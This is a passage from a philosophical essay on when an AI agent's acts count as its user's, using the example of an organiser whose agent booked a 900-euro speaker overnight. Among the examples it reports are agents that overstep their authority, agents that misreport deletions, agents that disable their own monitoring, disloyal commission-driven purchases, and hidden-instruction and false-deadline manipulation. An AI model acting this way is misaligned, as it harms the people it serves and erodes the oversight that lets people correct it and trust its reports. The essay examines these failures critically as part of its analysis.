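Critics in the tradition of the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer object that no amount of feedback can make an AI system a partner in agency. They define practical reason as the capacity to act in the light of values and lived experience, and hold that a system without it can only be a tool. For example, an AI system can calculate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, but it cannot feel how much his remorse matters. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives.

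This objection doesn't undermine the extended mind thesis, which never required a notebook to have practical reason. It is more serious for a group whose members are supposed to be agents. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that judges also have to infer remorse, often with considerable bias, and that the members of a collective agent don't need to understand each other's experience. The human can supply the practical reason for the whole.

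That seems a good answer as long as the person's judgement enters into the decision, which it might not in one of the paper's own examples. Drones and human operators respond to a flood, and the AI component departs from the protocol by putting evacuation ahead of a fire. The paper credits the whole system with agency for adapting. But if the software changed the priorities while the operators were busy with something else, their moral judgement played no part, and it is natural to say that the software made the change.

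### The organiser and the programmer

The lecture series has the same problem. The organiser and her AI agent broadly shared a goal, but they differed on how much it was worth, which she learned only from the invoice. Their goals could also diverge for commercial reasons. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, treats language models as part of extended human agency, but cites critics who warn that companies often design digital systems to serve interests opposed to their users'. If the agent favoured speakers from a bureau that paid its maker, it would be strange to call that preference part of the organiser's mind.

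The pair easily satisfies functional complementarity, since the agent can search for speakers at three in the morning and the organiser can tell a good talk from a bad one. But the organiser and her bank also satisfy this condition easily. The pair does badly on stable interactivity, because the agent made its decision in one night without hearing from her, and she corrected it only once, after the money was committed.

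A programmer who works side by side with a coding agent makes a much better candidate. She starts a function and the agent proposes the rest. She keeps half of it, rewrites the other half and runs the tests, and the agent reads both her changes and the error messages before it proposes something else. They may do this dozens of times in an hour. Her idea of what the program should do develops along the way, so it would be misleading to say that she had a complete plan and the agent typed it out. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for such processes, which lie between creation that a person steers from within and cognition that extends into outside resources. (Barandiaran, as his remarks at the 2026 symposium show, doesn't think that this makes the AI system an agent.)

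This pair satisfies all three criteria about as well as any existing one could. The programmer notices the agent's suggestions, but Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, deny that a tool must drop out of awareness to become part of the mind. Some philosophers have held that it must, as a cane does for a blind person who is used to it. She also checks what she accepts, so the pair doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic endorsement, but the agent can still be an AI extender. It therefore seems reasonable to call her an extended programmer and to say that she wrote the program, as we say that an accountant worked out a total on a spreadsheet. We don't need a group agent to explain anything she does.

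Now suppose she gives the coding agent a standing delegation to fix whatever bugs customers report overnight, and in the morning she finds twelve changes. If she reads each one carefully, she is reviewing them as she would a colleague's work. If she approves them unread, they enter the program without her having thought about them. Either way, the agent is no longer an extender in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's sense, because it now finds the problems and decides to fix them by itself, even though its ability to write code may not have changed. As people delegate longer tasks, more of them will be in this second situation than in the first.

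A defender of the extended mind could object that the programmer's failure to follow what the coding agent was doing doesn't by itself show that it is not part of her, since people don't keep track of their own brains either. A driver brakes before she is aware of the child in the road, and we still say that *she* braked. But the driver's reflex has no goal that it would pursue without her, whereas the coding agent would go on fixing bugs if the programmer resigned. On List and Pettit's definition, the coding agent is an agent in its own right, and greater initiative makes it a more complete one.

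The same independence makes a coding agent a better candidate for membership in a group. Members of a company don't follow everything their colleagues do, but the company remains one agent because budgets, reports and meetings keep its decisions roughly consistent. The programmer and several coding agents could adopt similar procedures and might then form a group agent that decides what goes into the program. Without such procedures, giving the AI more initiative would leave the two parties knowing less about each other's work and would not create a group agent.

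Clark holds that cognition remains centred on the human organism even when it extends beyond the body. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this assumption and proposes that a machine's cognition might extend into people. Suppose the lecture-series agent runs everything for months, occasionally asks the organiser whether she likes a certain speaker, and accepts her answers without question. She would then have the same role for the agent as the notebook has for Otto.

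On the night of the cancellation, the agent didn't ask her anything. She had neither made the decision nor accepted it, so the agent was not working as part of her mind. The two of them also had no procedure that could have made it a group decision. If the booking still counts as hers, that can't be because a larger agent that includes her made it.

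## When does an AI system's act count as the act of the person it serves?

If you give a lawyer power of attorney, you can sell your house without being present. The lawyer signs the papers, but you are the one who sells the house, and the two of you need not form a larger agent. Philosophers call this proxy agency: one party's act counts, under set conditions, as another's. Perhaps the organiser engaged the replacement speaker in this way, through the AI agent, while she slept.

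### Speaking for a company

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, starts with the example of a spokesperson. When she reads out a statement, her company announces something, even if almost none of its other employees take part. Her statement counts as the company's because the company has authorised her to speak for it, and only within the limits of that authorisation. If she adds that she dislikes the new logo, the company has not announced that. The audience must also be able to recognise that she is speaking as the spokesperson rather than for herself.

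A spokesperson must also have accepted the job. Ludwig explains this with Searle's notion of a status function, which is a function that something can serve only because people agree to treat it that way. Banknotes and the king in chess have status functions. So do judges and spokespeople, but they have to exercise their own agency to perform theirs. A spokesperson follows the rules of her role as a party to the arrangement, whereas prisoners of war have a status given to them by others, and their captors enforce its rules whether or not the prisoners agree.

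Some proxies decide much more than a spokesperson with a fixed text does. In another of Ludwig's examples, a client gives a proxy power of attorney over her investments and tells the proxy to use their best judgment. The client counts as buying and selling whatever shares the proxy chooses. She is intentionally managing her investments, but she does not intentionally buy those particular shares and may not know that she owns them. On Ludwig's account, a proxy can decide whether to start something as well as what form it takes, so the organiser's being asleep does not rule out that she acted.

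*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez 2026) divides a proxy action into two intentional events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution. The principal contributes a power to do something, such as selling her house, and the proxy contributes the performance. The principal can't contribute a power she lacks, so she can't authorise an estate agent to sell her neighbours' house. If the proxy stays within the power, the principal is the author of the action. Otherwise, the proxy is.

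Even then, the action may be the principal's only under a general description. Suppose a company tells its spokesperson to announce a new policy but leaves the wording to her, and she uses a derogatory expression. Garcia-Godinez thinks the company announced the policy but may not be the author of those words. Similarly, the organiser did her part when she wrote the instruction and handed over the card. If the AI agent can be her proxy, she engaged a replacement speaker that night, but she did not intentionally engage this one for 900 euros.

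### Pens, messengers and deputies

People act through instruments and messengers as well as proxies. An instrument, such as a pen, needs no authorisation. A messenger carries a decision that someone else has made, while a proxy with discretion makes part of the decision. An AI agent can play any of these roles. If the organiser dictates an invitation and the agent corrects her spelling, it is little more than an instrument. If she picks the speaker and the fee and has the agent send the offer, it is a messenger. On the night of the cancellation, the agent acted as a proxy with discretion because it chose the speaker, the fee and the timing.

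On Garcia-Godinez's account, something can do a proxy's work without being a proxy, because a proxy must be an autonomous agent and must accept its role. A dog can't be its owner's proxy, because nobody can authorise a dog to do anything. He thinks acceptance matters because it gives the proxy its own reason to act. A spokesperson may not care why her company has adopted a policy, but by accepting her role she has taken on an obligation to announce it.

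Unlike the dog, the AI agent can process the terms of a mandate and adjust what it does to fit them. If the organiser asks whether it accepts the job, it will say yes, but it would say yes to almost anyone and had no real opportunity to refuse. Gilbert's account of acting together requires each partner to owe the other something. Anyone who doubts that an AI system can owe its partner anything should also doubt that it can accept an obligation to act for the organiser.

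Even if the doubters are right, it would be odd if the organiser could disown her invitation to the speaker because her software had never truly agreed to send it. Acceptance matters mostly for the relation between principal and proxy. It protects people from having duties forced on them and makes it fair to criticise a proxy who goes too far. The speaker only needs to know whether the organiser stands behind the invitation.

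Ludwig's theory suggests a way to get this result without a proxy in his sense, because things can have status functions without accepting them. A royal seal, for example, made a letter the king's. People could likewise treat messages from the organiser's system as her invitations, so that the messages have a status even if the system has no role. The comparison is imperfect, because somebody at court decided which letters to seal, while the AI agent decides what to send. But the organiser authorised it to decide. If she had appointed a human deputy with poor judgment, the deputy's choices within the mandate would still count as hers, and it is hard to see why a machine's choices shouldn't.

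### Who has to recognise a proxy?

Although the system's own acceptance matters little, a case from Ludwig suggests that recognition by other people is not all that counts. A court appoints a guardian to manage a child's money, and everyone accepts the guardian's power to do so. Yet we say that the guardian acts for the child, not that the child buys and sells things, because the child never authorised anyone. Similarly, if a prankster set up an AI agent that wrote to speakers in the organiser's name, the whole town might wrongly believe that the invitations were hers.

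Recognition by others may still be necessary. Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, adopts Luciano Floridi's view that a proxy must both stand for someone and be able to stand in for them. The word "cup" stands for a cup, but you can't drink from it. Oat milk can stand in for cow's milk without representing it. In Sweeney's example, Bill can no longer attend his community council and sends John as his proxy. John represents Bill faithfully, but over time the other members forget about Bill and treat John as speaking for himself. Sweeney thinks the proxy relation could then begin to fail, and it might no longer be reasonable to hold Bill responsible for what John does there.

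Other people can also refuse to recognise a proxy at all. According to *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), this is at stake when a platform bars AI agents from its users' accounts. The paper discusses disputes between Amazon and Perplexity over shopping agents and between WeChat and Doubao over agents in a messaging service. The platform lets the user do the same things by hand but objects to a machine doing them. Zhang and Xu propose that a platform should lose the right to refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets verifiable conditions, such as explicit authorisation, revocability and an audit trail. This seems reasonable for shopping but is harder to justify in a messaging service, where an agent would also read messages from people who never authorised it.

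### Answering for what you would not have done

Sweeney is mainly interested in an avatar that doesn't need its owner's attention. It would learn from the owner's conversations and decisions, and could then attend a meeting in the owner's place. Sweeney says the proxy relation rests on mutual consent, but she counts such an avatar as a full proxy without asking how it would consent.

Sweeney thinks that the proxy relation leaves no responsibility gap, because it identifies the person who has to answer for what the proxy does. She worries instead about an epistemic gap. A proxy often has to act without knowing what the person it represents would do, so that person may have to answer for something they would never have done.

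This can happen even with strict instructions. If you tell your proxy whom to vote for and your candidate withdraws just before the vote, the proxy has to decide whether to abstain or choose someone else for you. Similarly, a medical proxy may know that you wanted to donate your organs, but the hospital asks whether it can have your whole body for research. The proxy might take your generosity about organs as a sign that you would agree, but would also have to consider that you wanted a traditional funeral. People deal with such questions by using common sense and asking your relatives. Sweeney doubts that an AI system will do this reliably. She also thinks it wouldn't help to tell the system to do nothing when in doubt, since doubtful cases are everywhere and doing nothing has consequences too. In the organiser's case, doing nothing might have left the stage empty.

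Human proxies face the same gap, so the question is how much worse AI systems are at filling it. Sweeney's evidence comes from older and simpler systems, such as those that recommend music or score defendants for courts. A language-model agent with access to a year of the organiser's email might guess her wishes better than a new assistant could, but only if it used what it found there. The lecture-series agent apparently didn't find out, or didn't ask, what she would pay for a speaker.

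Sweeney's claim that there is no responsibility gap holds only while the proxy keeps to its job. If John starts a fight while standing in for Bill at the council meeting, John is responsible and Bill isn't. An AI agent can also go beyond its job. Garcia-Godinez's rule would then make the agent the author of the act and require it to compensate the principal for any damage. The agent has nothing to pay with, so the fear that nobody will answer for the harm returns. Sweeney also warns that too much responsibility could fall on the person represented. For example, an employer could have avatars stand in for its staff so that there is always an employee to blame.

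### What the law asks of an agent

Courts have long had to decide when one person's dealings bind another, and in common-law countries the rules for this are called the law of agency. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes these rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law.

A legal agency relationship requires the principal to indicate that she wants another party to act on her behalf and under her control, and that party to agree. She keeps the right to assess the agent's work, give new instructions and end the relationship. As a fiduciary, someone entrusted with another's affairs, the agent must put her interests before his own, act with care, keep her informed and stay within his authority. She must cover the costs he incurs within that authority. Garcia-Godinez's proxies have no general duty of loyalty, so someone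 could be a proxy in his sense without being a good legal agent.

Actual authority comes from what the principal has conveyed to the agent. It includes whatever the agent reasonably understands her to want, because no instruction covers everything. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although two other services would have cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had the authority to choose the most expensive service, since the matter was urgent and the boss set no limit. A principal who grants wide discretion has to accept what the agent reasonably does with it, even if she later regrets granting it.

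Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. If a gallery puts a man at its sales desk, customers can normally rely on the price he agrees with them, even if the gallery has privately told him never to give discounts. Desai and Riedl point out that without rules to protect third parties, principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, and nobody would want to deal with an agent.

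### Do AI agents fit?

Software can't give the assent that the *Restatement* requires of an agent, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law only by analogy. They treat it as a list of problems that arise when one person acts for another, and look for engineering solutions.

Technical controls can effectively limit an AI agent's authority. The agent usually affects other computer systems through interfaces that those systems provide, and an interface can demand proof of identity or reject a request. Similarly, a payment card that declines sums above 300 euros enforces that limit even if a human assistant ignores an instruction not to spend more.

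Loyalty is more difficult because developers train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but an agent can be helpful without being loyal. Desai and Riedl imagine a user who asks for a phonograph for under 450 dollars. One shop sells a model for 300, but the agent buys the identical model from another shop for 350 because the company behind the agent earns a commission there. The user gets what she asked for, but a human agent who did this would have breached his duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to also train AI agents to be loyal and to disclose that they are acting for someone.

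Cheong, Hua and colleagues are less hopeful in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. They argue that agency law is built for one principal instructing one agent. But an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer of the application, and the user. These companies can also influence it in a way that nobody can influence a human agent. A developer does something like rewriting how an AI agent thinks before the user ever uses it, whereas an outsider who bribes an estate agent can't rewrite how she thinks. Outsiders can also interfere with an AI agent by hiding instructions in a document that it reads.

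Cheong and colleagues find failures under every duty they examine. They cite Shapira and colleagues (2026), who documented AI agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after an outsider made a request sound urgent. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Another assured a researcher that it had deleted some names, but it had removed them from one file and still had them in the current session.

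These examples don't quite show that AI agents are not agents. A lawyer who steals from his client is still her lawyer, and that is partly why the theft is so serious. Someone who breaches an agent's duties is a bad agent, but he must have those duties to breach them. The stronger argument is that AI agents can't have such duties, because they don't consent to them and have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Kolt (2026) similarly thinks that, in practice, agency law is good at identifying what can go wrong, but that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

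Both papers deny that AI agents are agents in the legal sense, but they differ over how far engineering can make up for that. They come closest to contradicting each other on disclosure. Desai and Riedl say that software can be made to inform its principal, with little room to disobey, while Cheong and colleagues say that an AI agent often can't report accurately on what it has done or why. Each is right about a different kind of disclosure. The organiser's bank can notify her of every payment, whatever the agent reports, but it can't tell her why the agent preferred this speaker to a cheaper one. Engineering can therefore do more to keep an AI agent within its authority than to make it loyal.

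These doubts are mostly about what the organiser can expect from her agent. They have less bearing on what the speaker can expect from the organiser, and courts have begun to decide cases on that second question.

### Chatbots in court

In 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, and the airline refused to refund the difference. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided the case in February 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) singles out the passage where the tribunal called this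 "a remarkable submission" and said that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

The airline's argument was strange, because a company doesn't normally escape liability by showing that its agent spoke for it. But the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a chatbot can be an agent or make a contract. Sookman (2024) explains in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that the airline lost for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it carelessly gave Moffatt false information on which he relied.

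A German court has since ruled similarly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case about two doctors whose company's chatbot falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and, as HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* reports, treated its answers as the company's own conduct. The court allowed an appeal, and in June the judgment was not yet final.

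In a Chinese case that went the other way, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and its answer included a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it generated a promise that he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that the chatbot was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and that there was no evidence that the provider had used it to convey an intention to pay. It also held that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise because such systems are so unpredictable. Neither side appealed.

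The cases arose under different laws, but their results conflict less than they appear to. Air Canada and the doctors' company put chatbots on their websites to answer customers' questions about their services. Liang's provider offered a system that would talk about anything, warned conspicuously that it might be wrong, and had never set it up to promise anyone money. Whether a system is an agent seems to matter less than what the company deploys it to do and what the company leads people to expect.

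### Does the organiser owe 900 euros?

The organiser set up her system to make promises. She pays in euros, so a court might not apply the common law to her case, but the common law's distinction between actual and apparent authority separates the issues well.

A reasonable assistant would take her instruction to keep the series running to include finding a replacement when a speaker cancelled. It is less certain that the instruction covered the 900-euro fee. If her 6,000 euros have to pay for ten evenings, she can afford an average of 600 euros each. Even so, 900 seems within the range a reasonable assistant might choose at short notice, rather like the expensive courier. It would be different if her emails showed that she had never paid anyone more than 300 euros, or if the talk was still two months away and the assistant could easily have asked her in the morning. Without such facts, the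 agent had actual authority, or would have had it if it were a person.

The legal test depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could ask what a reasonable person with the same instruction and the same emails would have believed, without settling whether an AI system has beliefs. It could also drop the analogy with a human agent and treat the system as the organiser's instrument, in which case she made the offer herself. She would owe the speaker 900 euros either way.

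Now suppose that she had privately told the agent to spend no more than 300 euros on any speaker, and it offered 900 anyway. It had no actual authority to make that offer. But if the offer came from her email address and was signed by her "AI assistant", the speaker could reasonably believe that the assistant was allowed to make it, because she had let it write to people from that address. The agent would then have apparent authority, and she would still owe him the money. She would have a better case if the fee was absurd for such a small series, or if the message said that she had to confirm every booking.

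In the original story, the agent wrote in the organiser's name, so the speaker may have thought she had written to him herself. If so, apparent authority doesn't strictly apply, because he had no belief about an assistant's powers. This would hardly help her, since she had given the system the means to write as her, and he had even less reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

If a human assistant had ignored her limit, she could have paid the speaker and claimed the money back from the assistant. She can't claim it back from the AI agent, because the only money it has is hers.

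## Under what conditions can initiative be delegated?

The organiser probably has to pay the speaker because she let an AI agent make offers in her name and left its terms vague. She could have asked months earlier what conditions should be met before software decides when to spend her money. Managers regularly face this question and answer it mostly by habit. They give a new assistant a small budget, stay reachable, and increase the budget if things go well. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to specify such conditions for AI systems.

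### Four questions about a delegation

*From Assistants to Agents*, an article published in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026, proposes a relational framework for human–AI co-agency with four dimensions. *From Fear to Framework*, a post about the article, puts each of them as a question:

- **Initiative:** who sets a process in motion?
- **Decision scope:** which decisions does the delegation cover, and how much depends on them?
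- **Oversight:** who is able to follow what happens, check it afterwards, and step in or change it?
- **Responsibility attribution:** who has to answer for the result if it does harm or somebody disputes it?

*Behind the Paper*, a companion post, explains why the framework considers more than a system's autonomy. An AI system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals and technical design, and a very capable system may operate under weak governance. People can also lose influence over a process while remaining part of it. In a workplace where AI systems allocate tasks and rank performance, for example, managers may formally keep their authority but find it harder to use.

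In the lecture series, the organiser started the year's programme and the AI agent started this booking, so either could be said to have taken the initiative. The agent's decision scope was wide, since the organiser gave it 6,000 euros and no limit on any single fee. Her oversight was limited, because she could review the booking the next morning but could not intervene that night. She remained answerable, at least to the speaker.

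Her arrangement is a problem because it combines wide scope with little oversight. The same budget would be unremarkable with a weekly meeting and a fee limit. But the framework doesn't say how much oversight a given scope requires. *From Fear to Framework* acknowledges this and offers the questions to teachers and officials without answering them. Other authors have tried to give conditions that a particular act either meets or fails.

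### Who can take it back?

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) holds that initiative is delegated only while someone keeps authority over how the agent uses it. A mandate is a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke, and the agent's behaviour on her behalf must originate from it. On this account, an agent is delegated if it has such a mandate and autonomous if it does not.

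This unusual use of "autonomous" separates three things that people often confuse: where a system's goals came from, who owns it, and who retains authority over what it does. A driverless car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives by itself. An agent can be autonomous even if somebody else wrote its goals and its owner can switch it off. The power to switch a system off and the power to revoke its mandate may also belong to different parties. The company that runs the organiser's agent can shut down the service, but only the organiser can withdraw the agent's permission to book speakers for her.

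If she transferred the 6,000 euros to the agent and gave up every right to call it off, the agent would become autonomous, even though its software and goal would be the same. Ferreira's distinction is therefore relational, although his test for whether a system is an agent at all is not. The test requires perception, standing intentions, some appraisal of what matters, constraints on choices, and feedback. A thermostat fails it, even though the temperature its owner sets counts as a minimal mandate.

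Because the organiser kept her authority, she delegated initiative rather than giving it away, but she may still have delegated it badly. She could revoke the mandate when she woke up, but that would not have cancelled her agreement with the speaker. A principal who forgets that her agent is running may also keep the right to stop it for years without using it. Ferreira adds requirements for good delegation, including a record of the agent's behaviour that the principal can inspect.

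### Permission without a command

Most accounts of delegation begin with an instruction to do something, but in a standing delegation that instruction may be months old. Ferreira holds that an instruction in the strict sense must come from someone with authority over the agent, tell it to act, and call for action now. A standing rule does not call for action now, so it "authorizes but does not command". When the speaker cancelled, the organiser's instruction permitted the agent to look for a replacement, but nobody had told it to do so that night.

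The agent therefore had to decide whether the cancellation called for a response, and if so, when and in what form. Ferreira calls this the activation problem. Besides booking someone, the agent could have asked the organiser, drawn up a shortlist, waited for the morning, or done nothing. He counts deliberate restraint as a form of behaviour, and wants the record to show whether an agent considered acting and held back or never noticed the occasion.

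His own example is an assistant that overhears a colleague asking its user for a revised report by Friday. The user agrees. Nobody has addressed or instructed the assistant, but it has a standing commitment to look after the user's obligations. It sees that Friday is full, reserves time earlier in the week and drafts an outline. It does not send anything, because its rules forbid unconfirmed messages, and it saves its question for a break in the conversation.

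Ferreira describes the decision to act as a comparison between how ready a commitment is to be acted on and a threshold that varies with the situation. The threshold rises when an act would be risky, when the agent is uncertain, or when an interruption would be disruptive. It falls when the matter is urgent or waiting would do harm. When readiness exceeds the threshold, the situation warrants a decision, but the agent must still choose among the actions it was already allowed to take. If several would be adequate, it should prefer the one that uses the fewest resources and leaves the least to undo. So even if the organiser's agent was allowed to spend 900 euros, it should not have done so if an equally suitable speaker would have come for 400.

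It is sensible to let an agent act more readily when a matter is urgent, but this gives outsiders a way to influence it. A speakers' bureau could write that its client is free only until midnight. Under Ferreira's rules, the agent must treat that email as evidence about the situation and never as an instruction, however commanding its tone. But a false deadline can still get the agent to act when it should have waited.

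Two further rules stop a mandate from expanding. When one agent passes work to another, it can't pass on more authority than it has. An agent may also use what it learns to act better within its limits, but not to extend them. If the organiser accepts three expensive bookings without complaint, the agent can infer that she likes such speakers, but her silence doesn't raise its spending limit. In 2026, agents sometimes took routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them, as ABC News reported that October in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

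### When is a guess good enough?

Ferreira leaves open how an agent should calculate its bar. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a much older but more exact rule. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email the user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want to schedule something. LookOut learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct or discard.

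Horvitz considers four outcomes, since the user either wants the act or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the act, given the evidence. The expected utility of acting is then

*p* · u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(act, unwanted),

and the expected utility of doing nothing is

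*p* · u(no act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) · u(no act, unwanted).

The program should act when the first sum is larger. Let *a* be what the user gains from the act, compared with inaction, if he wants it, and let *b* be what he loses by it if he doesn't. The two sums are equal when *pa* = (1 − *p*)*b*, so the threshold is

*p*\* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose the organiser gains 0.7 if the agent books a speaker she wants and loses 1 if it books one she doesn't. Then *p*\* is 1/1.7, or about 0.59. If she would instead lose 10 from an unwanted booking, perhaps because the speaker won't let her cancel and she has little money left, *p*\* rises to 10/10.7, or about 0.93. (Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so the units can be anything.) An agent that is 80 percent sure she would want the booking should go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

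Horvitz also lets the program ask the user. Asking is usually worth less than doing what the user wants, because it takes the user's time, but an unwelcome question does less harm than an unwelcome act. The program therefore asks above one threshold and acts above a higher one. Suppose that asking the organiser is worth 0.5 if she wants the booking, since she would still get her speaker after a short delay, and −0.1 if she doesn't. If the speaker will probably have accepted another engagement by morning, asking is worth only 0.1 even if she wants the booking. The thresholds are then as follows.

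| | Unwanted booking costs 1 | Unwanted booking costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't ask | Act above 0.59 | Act above 0.93 |
| It can ask, and the speaker will wait | Ask above 0.17, act above 0.82 | Ask above 0.17, act above 0.98 |
| It can ask, but the speaker will probably be gone | Ask above 0.50, act above 0.60 | Ask above 0.50, act above 0.94 |

Being able to ask the organiser makes a large difference. An agent that is 80 percent sure should now ask whenever the speaker will wait, even if a mistake would do little harm. It should book him without asking only if he will probably be unavailable by morning and a mistake would do little harm. The organiser's being asleep was therefore a reason to go ahead without her only to the extent that the delay would have lost her something.

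The numbers are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them. LookOut came with default utilities but let users enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. The organiser could also tell her agent how sure it has to be, but she would find it hard to check whether the agent is right 80 percent of the time when it reports being 80 percent sure.

Horvitz also recommends doing less when the system is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it showed the whole week. The lecture-series agent could have asked the speaker to hold the evening until ten the next morning, which would have had no downside for the organiser and left the decision to her.

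Horvitz's rule does not account for permission. It did not need to in 1999, because opening a calendar window commits the user to nothing and affects nobody else. An agent with a payment card, however, can commit its principal to a contract. The rule's utilities also include only what happens to the user, so they would leave out the inconvenience to a speaker whose booking the organiser cancels the next day.

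### Wanted but not authorised

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a delegation envelope as the set of acts that an agent may perform without asking for permission. An act must pass four tests to be in the envelope. The right-hand column shows how these tests apply to the booking.

| Test | What it asks | In the lecture series |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Is this what the principal asked for? | Does "keep the series running" include replacing a speaker who cancels? |
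| Evidentiary | Does the act rest on admissible, current information? | Did the cancellation really come from the speaker, and is the quoted fee up to date? |
| Procedural | Is the agent using a permitted method? | May it make a binding offer by email, or only a provisional one? |
| Institutional | Does it have the authority? | May it commit 900 euros in the organiser's name? |

If an act passes all four tests, the agent may go ahead. If the act is on the boundary, the agent should ask, and if it is outside the boundary, the agent should refer the matter to a person or leave it alone. In the main example, an agent rebooks an employee's business trip after a meeting has moved. If the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, the agent may act alone, but only to reserve the fare and draft a message. The purchase still needs approval.

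Often the agent can't be certain that an act passes. Armesto and Kolb then require that

Pr(all four tests hold, given the evidence) ≥ α(*R*),

where *R* is the severity of the act and the threshold α never falls as *R* rises. This is stricter than it looks, because the probability concerns all four tests together. If the agent is 95 percent sure of each, and the tests are independent, it is only about 81 percent sure that the act passes them all. That may be enough for reserving a date but not for spending 900 euros.

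Horvitz also requires more confidence for more serious acts, but his agent must be confident that the user wants the act, whereas the envelope requires confidence that the agent has permission to perform it. Wanting an act doesn't amount to permission, because people want many things done that they haven't authorised anyone to do for them.

Suppose the organiser had told the agent to ask her before committing more than 300 euros. The speaker cancels, and the agent finds a replacement who charges 900 euros and whom she has praised in five emails. The agent correctly predicts, with 99 percent probability, that she would want him. That probability exceeds every threshold in the table above, even the one for an expensive mistake when the agent could ask. By Horvitz's rule, the agent should book him, and it does. But the booking fails the institutional test because the fee is above her limit and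 the agent did not ask, so it lies outside the envelope. She is delighted when she wakes up, and the booking was worth making, but she had not authorised it.

Armesto and Kolb call this kind of failure misclosure. The agent's answer would pass an ordinary test of competence, but the agent lacked something else the act required. A legal assistant may likewise draft a good clause but not be allowed to send it. The organiser can approve the booking afterwards, but she has reason to mind even if she likes the result. If the agent observes her limit only when it thinks she would object to the booking, she can't rely on the limit when she plans the rest of the year.

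A defender of Horvitz's rule could count the breach among the harms it weighs. The organiser would suffer this harm even when she wants the speaker, so it reduces *a*, the gain from a wanted booking. If the harm outweighs the value of the booking, *a* becomes negative and the agent should not act, however sure it is that she wants the speaker. This gives the right answer, but the probability that she wants the speaker no longer matters. The agent has to know what she permitted before it can use the rule.

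An act can also be authorised but not worth doing. If she had allowed the agent to spend up to 1,000 euros on any speaker, spending 900 on a dull one would be within its authority but a waste of money.

In the original story, she set no limit for individual speakers, so the agent had to infer what she had authorised from her instruction and her emails, the same sources it would use to guess what she wants. (Actual authority in law is similarly based on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want.) The vaguer a mandate is, the harder it is to distinguish what the principal has authorised from what the principal wants. This seems a better reason to write limits down than any general distrust of AI agents.

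Permission for single acts is also not enough. Armesto and Kolb point out that a company may allow someone to draft payments and to approve them, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. In a standing delegation, acts can also add up. If the organiser's budget has to cover ten evenings and the agent books four speakers at 900 euros each, each booking may look reasonable for its own evening, but together they leave 400 euros for each of the other six.

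Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that an institution can authorise harmful acts, so they do not claim that authorisation makes an act good. They also count it as a failure when an agent refers trivial matters to a person, because an agent that asks about everything is unusable. They have not yet tested their approach, but they propose an experiment in which researchers take a task that an agent can do, change only one condition, such as its permission to send the result, and compare which remedies help. They predict that stating the missing condition will fix failures of this kind, but that giving the agent more time to reason will not.

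### Is anyone in control?

Nobody may seem to be in control while the organiser sleeps, even if every booking stays within her limits. Campaigners against autonomous weapons raised a more serious form of this worry and demanded that such weapons remain under "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define the phrase philosophically. In their view, a person's presence is not enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has no meaningful control over it. They also think a highly autonomous system can still be under human control if it meets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

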